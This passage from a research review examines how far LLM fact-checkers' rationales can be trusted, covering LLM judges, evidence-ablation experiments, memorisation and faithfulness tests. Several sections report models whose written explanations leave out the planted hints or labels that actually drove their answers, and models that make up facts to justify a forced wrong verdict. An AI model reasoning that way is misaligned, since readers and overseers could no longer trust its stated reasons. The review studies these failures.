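This condition appears to contain an error. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so multiplying it by 0.99 raises the threshold. The selected steps must make the model slightly more confident than the full rationale does, so the full rationale itself would fail the test. The intended factor was probably 1.01. Even with that factor, a model that is 99% confident after reading every step would have to remain about 98.99% confident after reading only a few. The low percentages may therefore be due as much to the strictness of the test as to the rationales.

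A rationale can also fail this test and still be sufficient in the usual sense. Failing means that no small group of steps justifies the verdict alone, but all the steps together may.

The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b wrote many more steps than models of similar size without special training in reasoning, and in nearly half of its rationales almost every step had a negative contribution. It also called too many claims fake. On one set of political claims its accuracy was 57%, compared with 87% for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Wang, Miao and colleagues call this over-verification, meaning that the more checks a model makes, the more likely it is to find some fault and call the claim fake. Such a system will reject many false claims for trivial reasons. The team used its measures mainly to select rationales for training.

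### Scoring each step

The Reasoning Integrity Score is more direct because it grades the correctness of every step. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, collected 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Three LLM judges graded each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong, and the majority decided the grade. A trace's score is the average of its step grades, and Advani classed traces scoring below 0.8 as flawed.

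In an example from the paper, a model has to find 15% of 80. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then gives the product as 12 instead of 16. The second mistake cancels the first, so the answer is right.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers with a flawed trace.

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | Science questions (ARC) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
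| Mistral-7B | 44.3 | 60.5 | 45.8 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2 | 59.4 | 47.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 62.7 | 83.8 | 61.4 | 69.3 |

The "50–69%" in the paper's abstract is the range of the averages in the last column. These figures are shares of correct answers, so unlike the 8.8% in CANDY, they have the right denominator for a wrong-reason rate. But none of the tasks was fact-checking. The closest is probably HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages and had the highest average rate (67.9%).

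The cutoff of 0.8 makes the result depend on the length of the trace. One wrong step in four gives a score of 0.75, which counts as flawed, but one in five gives exactly 0.80, which does not. A ten-step trace whose decisive last step is a guess would score 0.9 and pass, while a four-step trace with two slightly imprecise steps would fail. Advani acknowledges that averaging can miss failures of the argument as a whole.

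Short traces are also sensitive to the judges' mistakes. If the judges wrongly gave 0 to one in ten correct steps, at random, 34% of sound four-step traces would contain at least one such step and count as flawed. The paper does not give the judges' actual false-alarm rate. Its kappa of 0.657, from a sample of 500 steps, measures agreement among the three LLM judges, not between the judges and people. Advani sorted 1,000 flawed steps by hand into calculation errors, hallucinations, logical leaps and "other", but had no category for correct steps that the judges had marked down.

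Advani also trained a small classifier to predict which traces fall below 0.8. It achieved a macro F1 of 0.86 and runs about 100 times faster than the LLM judges, but it learned from their decisions and will tend to repeat their mistakes.

### Rationales that judge models write

LLM judges usually explain their grades, and the explanation can be wrong even when the grade is right. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, using pairs of chatbot answers for which people had chosen the better one and given their reasons. GPT-5 broke each person's reasons into separate points. Nineteen models chose the better answer and listed five reasons, and another model matched the two lists one to one. The paper's measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the human points that also appear in the model's list.

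Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one comparison of answers to a request for advertisements of no more than 100 characters, both models chose the answer that people had preferred. o3 detected that the other answer exceeded the limit and omitted the product's name. o3-mini cited the chosen answer's emoji and its statement that the advertisements were under 100 characters, without checking their length.

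Even the best models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. As with the expert comparisons in *Beyond Verdicts*, reasons that did not match may still be sound. The limit of five reasons also lowers the highest possible score, because a model could match at most five points when a person made seven. The measure is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often their reasons are bad.

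*PRIMEAPE* examines whether judge models' rationales support their verdicts. Twelve models compared pairs of answers in seven languages for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. People then read a sample of the rationales, without seeing the question or the answers, and inferred which answer the judge had preferred. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, readers inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human label from 2%. When the verdict was correct, the rationale matched it about 85% of the time, so a rationale that fits its verdict is not evidence that the verdict is right.

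The benchmark also includes an automatic version of this check, in which an entailment model infers the verdict from the rationale. The model agreed with the human readers on 72% of the judges' rationales, whereas two readers agreed with each other on 92%. It recovered the judge's own verdict from 70% of the rationales for wrong verdicts instead of 87%, which made the judges look less consistent than they were. In Yoruba, it identified the preference in only 56% of rationales written by people, so the researchers excluded that language from the automatic results.

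The entailment model's accuracy varied by judge. It agreed with human readers on 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales and 54% of Qwen3-32B's, though these figures are based on only 24 to 39 rationales per judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the highest automatic consistency score, perhaps partly because its prose was easier for the entailment model to process. WSP could have the same problem, since one model's quotations may be easier to confirm than another's.

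Asking judges for a rationale did not reliably improve their verdicts. It raised agreement with people by 1.4 points (macro F1) when judges assessed all five criteria together, and lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed each criterion separately. Most of the gain came from three weak models, which became more likely to give a readable verdict.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

Model judges do best when the question is narrow. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), models decided whether sources supported individual claims. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the first human annotator on 90% of claims and with the second on 95%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 82% and 94%. The two annotators agreed on 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled, so these judges were about as reliable as a second person. GPT-5.2 was stricter than the first annotator, and most of their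 disagreements were over 12 claims that the annotator accepted but the model flagged as overstated or otherwise unsupported.

Smaller judges make more mistakes. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared their decisions with one annotator's labels of whether 492 summary sentences were supported by the source documents. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%. If errors are independent, a judge that misjudges 10% of sentences will make at least one mistake in 41% of five-sentence rationales, and one that misjudges 29% will do so in 82%.

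Broader questions, such as whether reasoning is thorough, give weaker results. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three automatic judges and three people rate reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09, on a scale similar to kappa). But each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the average human rating (0.16 to 0.33). Some of that weakness must come from the human ratings, since an average of three ratings that barely agree is an unreliable benchmark. The result still shows that agreement among judges, such as Advani's kappa of 0.657, cannot be used as a measure of agreement with people.

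Judges may agree because they make the same mistakes. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with one another and 0.28 with the human labels. On the comparisons that one of them got wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, and a majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge. Each label came from one annotator, with a later review, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable differences of opinion. Such differences would not explain why most judges also tended to choose whichever answer came first. On average, they chose the first answer in both orders for 15% of comparisons, and the second in both orders for 4%.

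The judges' rationales rarely reveal such influences. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labelling an answer as "new" made two judge models more likely to choose it, but their rationales usually cited the quality of the content and did not mention the label.

A judge's measured reliability also depends on which people it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not rating at random, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's did. The two groups seem to have valued different things. The measured reliability of a judge of rationales would likewise depend on whether the people who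 validated it were looking for false statements, missing steps or poor writing.

Even an accurate judge can greatly exaggerate a low wrong-reason rate. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 correct verdicts have wrong rationales, close to the 2.7% estimated for CANDY. A judge that catches 90% of the wrong rationales and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones will flag 27 + 97 = 124. The apparent rate is 12.4%, four times the true 3%, and more than three-quarters of the flagged rationales are sound. The correction used for WSP recovers the true rate:

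(0.124 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.03

This works only if the researcher knows the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate for the same kind of rationale. The researcher can estimate the hit rate by planting errors. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model answers a question correctly but gives a deliberately wrong explanation, and a judge has to notice. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this estimate could be too high. Estimating the false-alarm rate requires rationales that people have already checked and found sound. The false-alarm rate matters more than the hit rate when wrong reasons are rare. In this example, a false-alarm rate of 12% instead of 10% would add 19 flagged rationales, while a hit rate of 80% instead of 90% would remove only three.

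## Experiments that remove or change the evidence

Researchers can test whether a system's verdicts depend on the evidence by removing or changing that evidence. If they do, removing the evidence should lower accuracy to the level of guessing, and reversing the evidence should reverse the verdicts. A system that still answers correctly without the evidence must be relying on something else, such as the wording of the claim or knowledge stored in its parameters.

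### Verdicts from the claim alone

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, to label FEVER claims without any evidence. It labelled 61.7% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label. NSMN, a leading system that read the evidence, was only about eight percentage points better.

Much of this success came from the way FEVER's annotators made claims false. They often added a negation, so 83% of the training claims containing "did not" were labelled "refuted", as were 90% of those containing "yet to". Knowledge of the world seemed to matter less, since another claim-only model scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones.

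To remove these cues, Schuster and colleagues took 239 pairs of claim and evidence that NSMN had labelled correctly. For each, they wrote a second pair with the same label but a contrary fact, then crossed the two:

| | Evidence: Tim Roth is English | Evidence: Tim Roth is American |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: he is an English actor** | Supported | Refuted |
| **Claim: he is an American actor** | Refuted | Supported |

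A system that ignores the evidence labels exactly two of the four pairs correctly. NSMN had labelled every original pair correctly, so if it had ignored the evidence, it would have got only one of the other three right (33%). Its accuracy on these new combinations was 58.7%, down from 81.8% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims, so it did use the evidence, though unreliably. BERT, this time given the evidence, fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

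Stronger models also learned the cues. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), the RoBERTa model labelled 79.1% of supported and refuted FEVER claims correctly without evidence and 92.2% with it. It must therefore have labelled at least 71.3% of the claims correctly both with and without evidence, which is 77% of its correct verdicts with evidence. Guessing accounts for some of this overlap, since it would get half the claims right.

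A later dataset, VitaminC, uses real changes in the evidence. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) collected over 100,000 Wikipedia edits that changed a fact, and described them in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. For example, when an editor updated Toyota Prius sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, the claim that the car had sold fewer than 5 million went from supported to refuted. A model trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56% of such cases, and in 86% after training on VitaminC as well.

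Newer models do better without special training. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 5,227 VitaminC pairs in which only a number in the evidence differed. The model judged the claim correctly against both versions of the evidence in 84% of the pairs.

### Masking the names in a claim

Large language models have read about many of the events in fact-checking benchmarks, so they can recall the answer. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) tested this on the 2,795 AVeriTeC claims labelled "supported" or "refuted". They asked Qwen3-14B whether each claim was true, without retrieving evidence. They then replaced names, places, dates and similar details with placeholders and asked again. The replacement program found nothing to replace in 241 claims, which left 2,554.

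The counts below follow from the published percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

| Gold label | Claims | Right, original wording | Right, masked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 819 | 345 (42.1%) | 107 (13.1%) | −238 |
| Refuted | 1,735 | 1,468 (84.6%) | 1,626 (93.7%) | +158 |
| All | 2,554 | 1,813 (71.0%) | 1,733 (67.8%) | −80 |

Masking made the model answer "false" more often. It got 238 fewer true claims right and 158 more false claims right, so accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points although the model's behaviour had changed greatly. Its accuracy on masked claims was almost exactly the 67.9% it would have got by always answering "false".

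Lu and Setiawan expected masking to make little difference to a model that verified claims from their content. But masking turned a claim about Russia and COVID-19 into "[place] has developed a new vaccine to fight [person]" (the program had mistaken the disease for a person). Nobody could verify that, so a model may answer "false" simply because the claim has become too vague.

They therefore ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. Masking raised its accuracy on supported claims from 39.4% to 68.6%, whereas it had lowered Qwen3-14B's. This is a weak control on its own, because GPT-2-XL was less accurate overall than always answering "false", and a more capable model might respond differently to missing information.

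Their comparison of confidence is more convincing. Masking the names lowered Qwen3-14B's confidence that a claim was true by 0.279 for true claims and 0.089 for false ones. GPT-2-XL's confidence rose by about 0.09 for both. The names had therefore helped Qwen3-14B tell true claims from false ones, but had barely helped GPT-2-XL. Phi-4, another recent model, behaved like Qwen3-14B.

Lu and Setiawan attribute most of the effect to memorised outcomes. Some of it may come from other, more general parametric knowledge, since a model that has learned that Russia has vaccine laboratories could rate the claim as plausible without having memorised the announcement.

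### Evidence that already contains the answer

The second source of hindsight in Lu and Setiawan's study is evidence published after the claim. They recovered publication dates for AVeriTeC's evidence where they could. They gave Qwen3-14B up to five passages per claim, first only from pages they could date to before the claim, then from all the evidence.

| Claims | Earlier evidence only | All evidence | Difference in points |
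|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier evidence found (1,361) | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some earlier evidence found (1,152) | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| All (2,513) | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

In the first row, the model had no evidence in the restricted condition, so the 9-point difference measures the effect of having any evidence. The 3.1-point difference in the second row is closer to the effect of hindsight, but it is an upper bound because the restricted condition also excluded pages that were hard to date. On QuanTemp++, a set of numerical claims, the difference was only 0.05 points. For 70% of those claims, the model saw the same passages in both conditions.

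A verdict based on later evidence can have a sound rationale, but the score overstates how well the system would have done when the claim first spread.

Retrieved pages may include the published fact-check, which lets a system copy the ruling. Lu and Setiawan removed pages from fact-checking sites, so their figures exclude such copying. They cite a 2022 paper by Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, which found that evidence in datasets such as MultiFC often came from the fact-check that gave the ruling. The documents supplied for the 2024 AVeriTeC contest had the same problem. A rationale copied from a fact-check may be correct, even though the system did none of the checking.

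### New claims that rest on old facts

Some benchmarks try to rule out memory by using only claims published after a model's training data ended. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, using 901 claims from the last three months of 2025. They asked six models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared its evidence with the evidence in the published fact-check. They called a claim potentially contaminated if the two sets of evidence were similar enough on all three text-similarity measures.

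The share of claims that met this test ranged from 17% for GPT-5.2 to 29% for Qwen3.5-122B. Qwen's training cutoff is unknown, so its training data may include some of the fact-checks.

Some of the claims repeated old facts. One was that an English town had cancelled a fireworks display so that a walrus could sleep, which news outlets had reported in 2022. Checking others required combining old facts. Models rejected the claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028, citing his birth in 2006 and the minimum age of 30 for senators. The published fact-check used the same argument. Both facts are true, but they don't quite disprove the claim, since a person can announce a run for an office for which he is ineligible.

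He and colleagues then gave the models web search and compared their results on contaminated and other claims. All six did better on the contaminated ones, by up to 11.34 points of macro-F1, although the differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were small enough to be chance. They describe this as inflation of up to 11.34 points, but it is a gap between two groups of claims. The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller. For accuracy, it equals the gap multiplied by the contaminated share, which is largest for Qwen3.5-122B:

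0.293 × 10.88 points ≈ 3.2 points

Even this may overstate the role of memory, because well-documented old facts are also easier to find by searching. Qwen3.5-122B made fewer exploratory query changes on contaminated claims (0.89 per claim, against 1.24 on the others), which either memory or easier searching could explain. The models also ranked differently in the two groups, but each model had its own set of contaminated claims, so the rankings compare models on different claims.

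### Changing the numbers in a claim

Researchers can also keep the evidence and change the claim so that the evidence no longer supports it. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) did this with true numerical claims. The table shows the percentage of claims that four of the tested models judged correctly without worked examples in the prompt. The right answer was "true" in the first row and "false" in the others.

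| Change | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.2 | 82.7 | 85.4 | 87.3 |
| Different number, in words | "12" to "fifteen" | 86.4 | 83.6 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| Wrong approximation | "1,025" to "about 1200" | 93.5 | 95.3 | 68.2 | 87.7 |
| Wrong range | "25" to "between 30 and 40" | 92.0 | 93.1 | 75.0 | 82.5 |
| Random number | "100,000" to "423,823" | 89.2 | 96.7 | 78.9 | 91.1 |
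| Minus sign added | "4%" to "-4%" | 33.3 | 54.9 | 25.5 | 62.8 |
| Number hidden | "100,000" to "#######" | 19.7 | 25.8 | 11.3 | 10.8 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed most ordinary changes of value, so their verdicts on those claims depended on comparing them with the evidence. GPT-4o mini missed 43% of the changed numbers written as words. Some errors occurred because models tolerated small differences. For example, one model treated $330,000 in the claim as a minor discrepancy from $300,000 in the evidence.

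The lowest scores are harder to interpret. Aarnes and Setty read the reasoning of two models and found that the models often treated a minus sign as a typing error and filled in hidden numbers from the evidence. This is a charitable way to read a damaged claim, and it relies on the evidence. A claim with a missing number is arguably unverifiable rather than false, but the models could answer only "true" or "false".

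They also found correct verdicts with wrong reasons, though they don't say how many. When the prompt included examples of altered claims, a model sometimes overlooked the hidden number and still rejected the claim because of a small discrepancy it had assumed.

The later study by Aarnes and Setty found similar weaknesses in GPT-5.4 Pro, which caught 86% to 93% of the ordinary changes but only 39% of the added minus signs and 17% of the hidden numbers. After training on unaltered claims, Qwen3-8B labelled 95.8% of true claims and 96.7% of false ones correctly, but when Aarnes and Setty altered the numbers in true claims to make them false, it rejected only 8.7%. It had apparently learned to judge the claims without comparing the numbers, which ordinary test claims could not reveal.

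### Removing the evidence a model cites

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, removed only the sentences that a model had cited, then had it judge the same claim from the remaining evidence. They repeated this for several rounds. Once the supporting sentences are gone, the model should answer "not enough information".

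One of their measures, immediate sensitivity, is the proportion of the original accuracy that disappears after the first removal:

immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first removal / accuracy before it)

If a model gets 80% of supported and refuted claims right with the cited sentences and 50% without them, its sensitivity is 1 − 50/80 = 0.375. A model that relied entirely on those sentences would score 1.

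Deng and colleagues found that models often kept their verdicts through every round of evidence removal. After the sentence that supported a claim about the band Queen was removed, Llama 3 8B cited an unrelated sentence for the same verdict. They conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence. That may be too strong, because useful evidence can remain after a removal if the document supports the claim in several places or the model cited the wrong sentence. They acknowledge that models can keep their verdicts because of poor citation as well as memory.

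Models can abstain when the remaining text is clearly about something else. They usually did so when Pavlíček and colleagues supplied only passages written for other claims, but they still gave 127 definite verdicts, 99 of which matched the verdicts they gave with the proper evidence.

Verdicts can also stay the same for a legitimate reason when the evidence changes. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had Llama 3.1 write supporting, refuting or neutral documents to guide a system's search. About half of the evidence retrieved was unique to each approach, yet the final verdicts changed little. The model may have ignored the evidence, or different pages may have led to the same correct conclusion.

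### When relying on memory is a fault

When a model reaches the same verdict without the evidence, its written rationale may still be true, since it can remember a fact such as the Tarn Bridge's opening date correctly. The model may also use the evidence when it has it. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 AVeriTeC claims. It got 81.0% right from the claim alone and 87.3% with the gold evidence, a difference of four claims. With passages retrieved by simple keyword matching, it got 38.1% right. Poor evidence changed many of its verdicts, even though it rarely needed good evidence to judge a claim correctly. The models that judged health claims better without the cited study showed a similar pattern.

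When the evidence is false, a model would do better to trust its memory. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how often seven models did so. They first asked each model for repeated verdicts without evidence, and counted it as confident if its answer never changed. They then supplied evidence that GPT-4o had altered to be false. Models that had been confident and right kept the correct verdict in 30% (Llama 3 8B) to 72% (DeepSeek-V3) of cases. When models had been confident and wrong, they switched to the correct verdict in only 25% to 44% of cases after seeing accurate evidence.

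Sun and colleagues count resistance to altered evidence as a success, whereas VitaminC counts it as a failure, because they ask systems different questions. Relying on memory is always a fault when a system has to say whether a document supports a claim, but if it has to say whether the claim is true, memory is a fault when it is wrong or out of date. "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", an example from Schuster and colleagues, was true until July 2019. Memory is also a problem when a system cites a page it didn't use to reach its verdict, because readers will think it checked the page.

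Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, openly rely on the model's memory to check claims. They argue that searching is slow and that irrelevant results can mislead a model. *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark of claims about US Supreme Court cases, offers some support for this. Its baseline did better on both verdicts and the cases cited when it had no web search.

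Their method, INTRA, estimates whether a claim is true from a model's internal activations. They tested it with three small models on nine datasets, measuring how often a method rates a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one (50% is chance). INTRA averaged 73.3%. The same models with web search averaged 77.5% but took about 20 times as much computing time. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, reached 84.0% without search, so a model with more stored knowledge can do better from memory than a small one with search results. INTRA produces only a score, which avoids false citations but gives readers no reasoning they can check.

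## Whether the written rationale determines the verdict

Readers who see a verdict with a rationale will probably assume that the rationale led to the verdict. Researchers test whether it did by changing one and observing the other, or by recording both as a working system checks a claim.

### Faithfulness tests

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed that a suggested answer in a prompt could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its explanation. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues inserted words into pairs of sentences until a model changed its label, then looked for those words in its explanation. When "a tall person in a suit" became "a tall person in a blue suit", a model switched from "neutral" to "contradiction", but its explanation was about height. For the worst-performing model, the test found such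 omissions on 37% to 59% of items, depending on the dataset. Atanasova and colleagues warn that these are not overall rates of unfaithfulness, because the test covers only inserted words and depends on how well a program finds them. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) questions whether such tests measure a model's actual reasoning, since they may measure only whether its outputs are consistent with one another.

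Newer reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, more often acknowledge planted cues that influence their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with planted hints. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answer texts. A fact-checker's published rationale usually corresponds to the final answer text, so readers may see the less faithful account.

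*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) started the reasoning of twelve open models with a flawed argument for a wrong answer and let them continue. It counted an output as faithful if each part agreed with the previous one or explained the change, and if the planted argument had altered the model's reasoning or answer. Overall, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. On claims about scientific tables, the task closest to fact-checking, 57.9% were faithful, ranging from 22.6% for gpt-oss-20b to 89.8% for Qwen3-32B.

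Most failures were inconsistencies, including what Han and colleagues call silent corrections, where the model reaches the correct answer without explaining why it abandoned the preceding argument. But their formula also seems to penalise some good behaviour. A model that openly refuted the planted argument and kept its original answer would count as unfaithful, because neither its reasoning nor its answer would have changed.

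### When the verdict settles

Most language models write from left to right, so a verdict that comes first cannot depend on the wording of the rationale after it. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, studied LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model without this restriction. It starts with a row of blanks and fills them in any order, using whatever text is already on either side. Devasier gave the model AVeriTeC claims with the annotators' evidence and asked for a verdict of "true" or "false" and a justification of about 48 tokens.

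LLaDA's verdict settled within the first few steps, long before the justification was complete, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. Accuracy was 86.2% with the verdict first and 89.0% with the justification first. Putting the justification first also made little difference for two ordinary models. Accuracy went from 69.7% to 72.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 89.5% to 88.0% for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on. *FaithLens* (2025) likewise reports that asking other verification models to explain before answering had little or no effect on their predictions.

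Devasier then blocked the verdict until the model had filled in a set share of the output.

| Share filled in before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The 25% delay probably had no effect because the first 10 to 16 of the 64 tokens were mostly formatting. With longer delays, the model often favoured the correct verdict early and reversed it as the justification grew. Devasier calls this refinement drift and attributes it to errors in the justification that gradually override a sound first judgement. Other accuracy figures in the paper imply that about 71% of the claims were refuted, so with the longest delay the model did no better than always answering "false". Some of the loss may come from the blocking, which forces the model to write a justification without the verdict it would normally settle first.

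### Forcing a wrong verdict and corrupting the justification

To test whether the verdict shapes the justification, Devasier fixed the wrong verdict and let LLaDA fill in the rest. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the fixed verdict and supported the correct one. In the other 56%, the model rationalised the error, using faulty logic (37% of all cases), invented facts (13%) or other failures (6%). These figures come from an LLM judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Devasier read about 50 justifications to define the categories but published no measure of the judge's accuracy.

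The reverse test supplied the justifications from this experiment, with telltale words such as "true" and "refuted" masked, and left only the verdict blank. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% for justifications written by AVeriTeC's annotators.

One claim is that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence states that she has been confirmed but gives no date. With the wrong verdict fixed, LLaDA generated a justification stating that the date was incorrect and that she was confirmed on September 26. When Devasier supplied this justification and left the verdict blank, the model answered "false". The gold label is "supported", although the model could not have determined the right date from the evidence.

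The justification can therefore change the verdict if it comes first, even though LLaDA normally settles the verdict before writing one. The size of the effect is uncertain. Accuracy with the corrupted justifications was 73.4% on refuted claims and only 17.2% on supported ones. Devasier suggests that masking removed most of the useful words from supporting justifications, while words such as "hoax" and "satire" still indicated refutations. It is also unclear whether the corrupted set included the 44% of justifications that had argued for the correct verdict. The 97.1% may be high partly because annotators' justifications tend to paraphrase the conclusion.

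A model that will write a rationale supporting a wrong verdict will presumably also write one for a verdict it guessed correctly. That rationale could be wrong, or it could be sound but have played no part in the decision. But Devasier tested only one fairly small model, with gold evidence and very short justifications. Longer justifications might help on claims that require several steps of reasoning.

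Studies of larger models on other tasks suggest that the role of written reasoning depends on the task's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations partway through its reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, the classifiers could predict answers to easy recall questions well before the written reasoning revealed them. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable more gradually as the reasoning progressed, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Checking a simple claim against a passage that settles it is probably more like answering the recall questions, and reaching a verdict early is not a fault if the claim needs little reasoning.

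In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to use an external tool. They could sometimes predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the models' activations reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the reversed decision. Models that write from left to right can therefore rationalise too, even when the reasoning comes before the answer.

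### A false rationale passed to a second model

In many systems, one model writes a rationale and a second model, the verifier, uses it to check the answer. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* tests what the rationale contributes to that check. On 400 questions that require combining several facts, the researchers kept the evidence and proposed answer the same but changed the rationale. They reworded it harmlessly, swapped a key name, date or place, or made it point to a different answer. The verifier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, returned a final answer and judged whether the evidence supported it.

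The table shows how often the support judgement differed from the one the verifier gave with the original rationale. The ranges cover three datasets.

| Change to the rationale | Verifier told to check the rationale | Verifier asked only about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | 1–4% | 0–2.5% |
| Key detail swapped | 34–55% | 10–17.5% |
| Points to a different answer | 35–51% | 14–22% |

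Repeating the original test unchanged altered only 1.5% of the judgements, so random variation cannot explain the effect. The false rationales changed the verifier's final answer less often, in 2% to 30% of cases. Leaving out the rationale hardly affected answer accuracy, so a good rationale added little once the verifier had the evidence and a proposed answer.

A changed judgement is not necessarily a mistake. In one example, the rationale was altered to place Fiorello La Guardia in Chicago instead of New York, and the verifier rejected the output although the answer was still correct. That is reasonable if the verifier is judging the answer and rationale together, but not if it is judging the answer alone. In a follow-up on 100 questions, the verifier judged the two separately. When a key detail in the rationale was swapped, it considered the answer supported in 90% of cases and the rationale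 faithful to the evidence in 12%. Its overall judgement was also favourable in only 12%, so it usually rejected outputs with false rationales even when it considered the answer supported.

The opposite error is to accept an output despite its false rationale. In the blind review described in the section on human annotation, the annotator accepted only one of ten corrupted rationales that the verifier had accepted. These ten cases don't show how often the verifier makes this error, because the researchers chose only corrupted rationales it had accepted. They also chose another 20 corrupted cases because the verifier had switched to "unsupported", and the annotator agreed with it on 19.

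A broader check better estimates how often the verifier misses a false rationale. Of 48 altered rationales, balanced by type of alteration and number of reasoning steps, 42 were actually corrupted, and the verifier accepted 16 of those (38%, 95% confidence interval about 25% to 53%). This miss rate applies to planted errors and doesn't measure how many ordinary outputs contain an undetected bad rationale. Among 100 unaltered rationales, the researchers found 11 with errors of this kind.

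In fact-checking, the verdict is the judgement of whether the evidence supports the claim, so a false rationale can change it directly. On a smaller set of claims from SciFact, swapping a key detail in the rationale changed the final label in 34% of cases, and making the rationale point to a different answer changed it in 45%.

The effect also depends on the verifier. On one of the question sets, corrupted rationales changed 75% to 77% of a Qwen model's support judgements, 28% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 2% to 8% of DeepSeek-R1's. DeepSeek-R1 may have worked out the answer from the evidence and largely ignored the rationale. This makes it hard to mislead, but it would also approve many correct answers with false rationales, even when told to check the rationales.

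### Tracing errors through a working system

A single model can also contradict itself. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues saved the evidence, the model's reply and the final verdict for each claim, and used these records to find the error in the Labor Day example from the first section. The judge, the model that reads the evidence and gives a verdict, marked the retrieved sentence as refuting the claim and reasoned accordingly, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. A program then changed this to "not enough information".

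The program applied four validation rules, which could change a verdict only to "not enough information". The table shows their effect on 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC. The judge was Qwen 3.5 with nine billion parameters. The system searched small collections of annotated evidence, so finding the right passage was easy.

| Rule | What it requires | Verdicts overturned | Had been correct | Became correct | Wrong before and after |
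|---|---|---|---|---|---|
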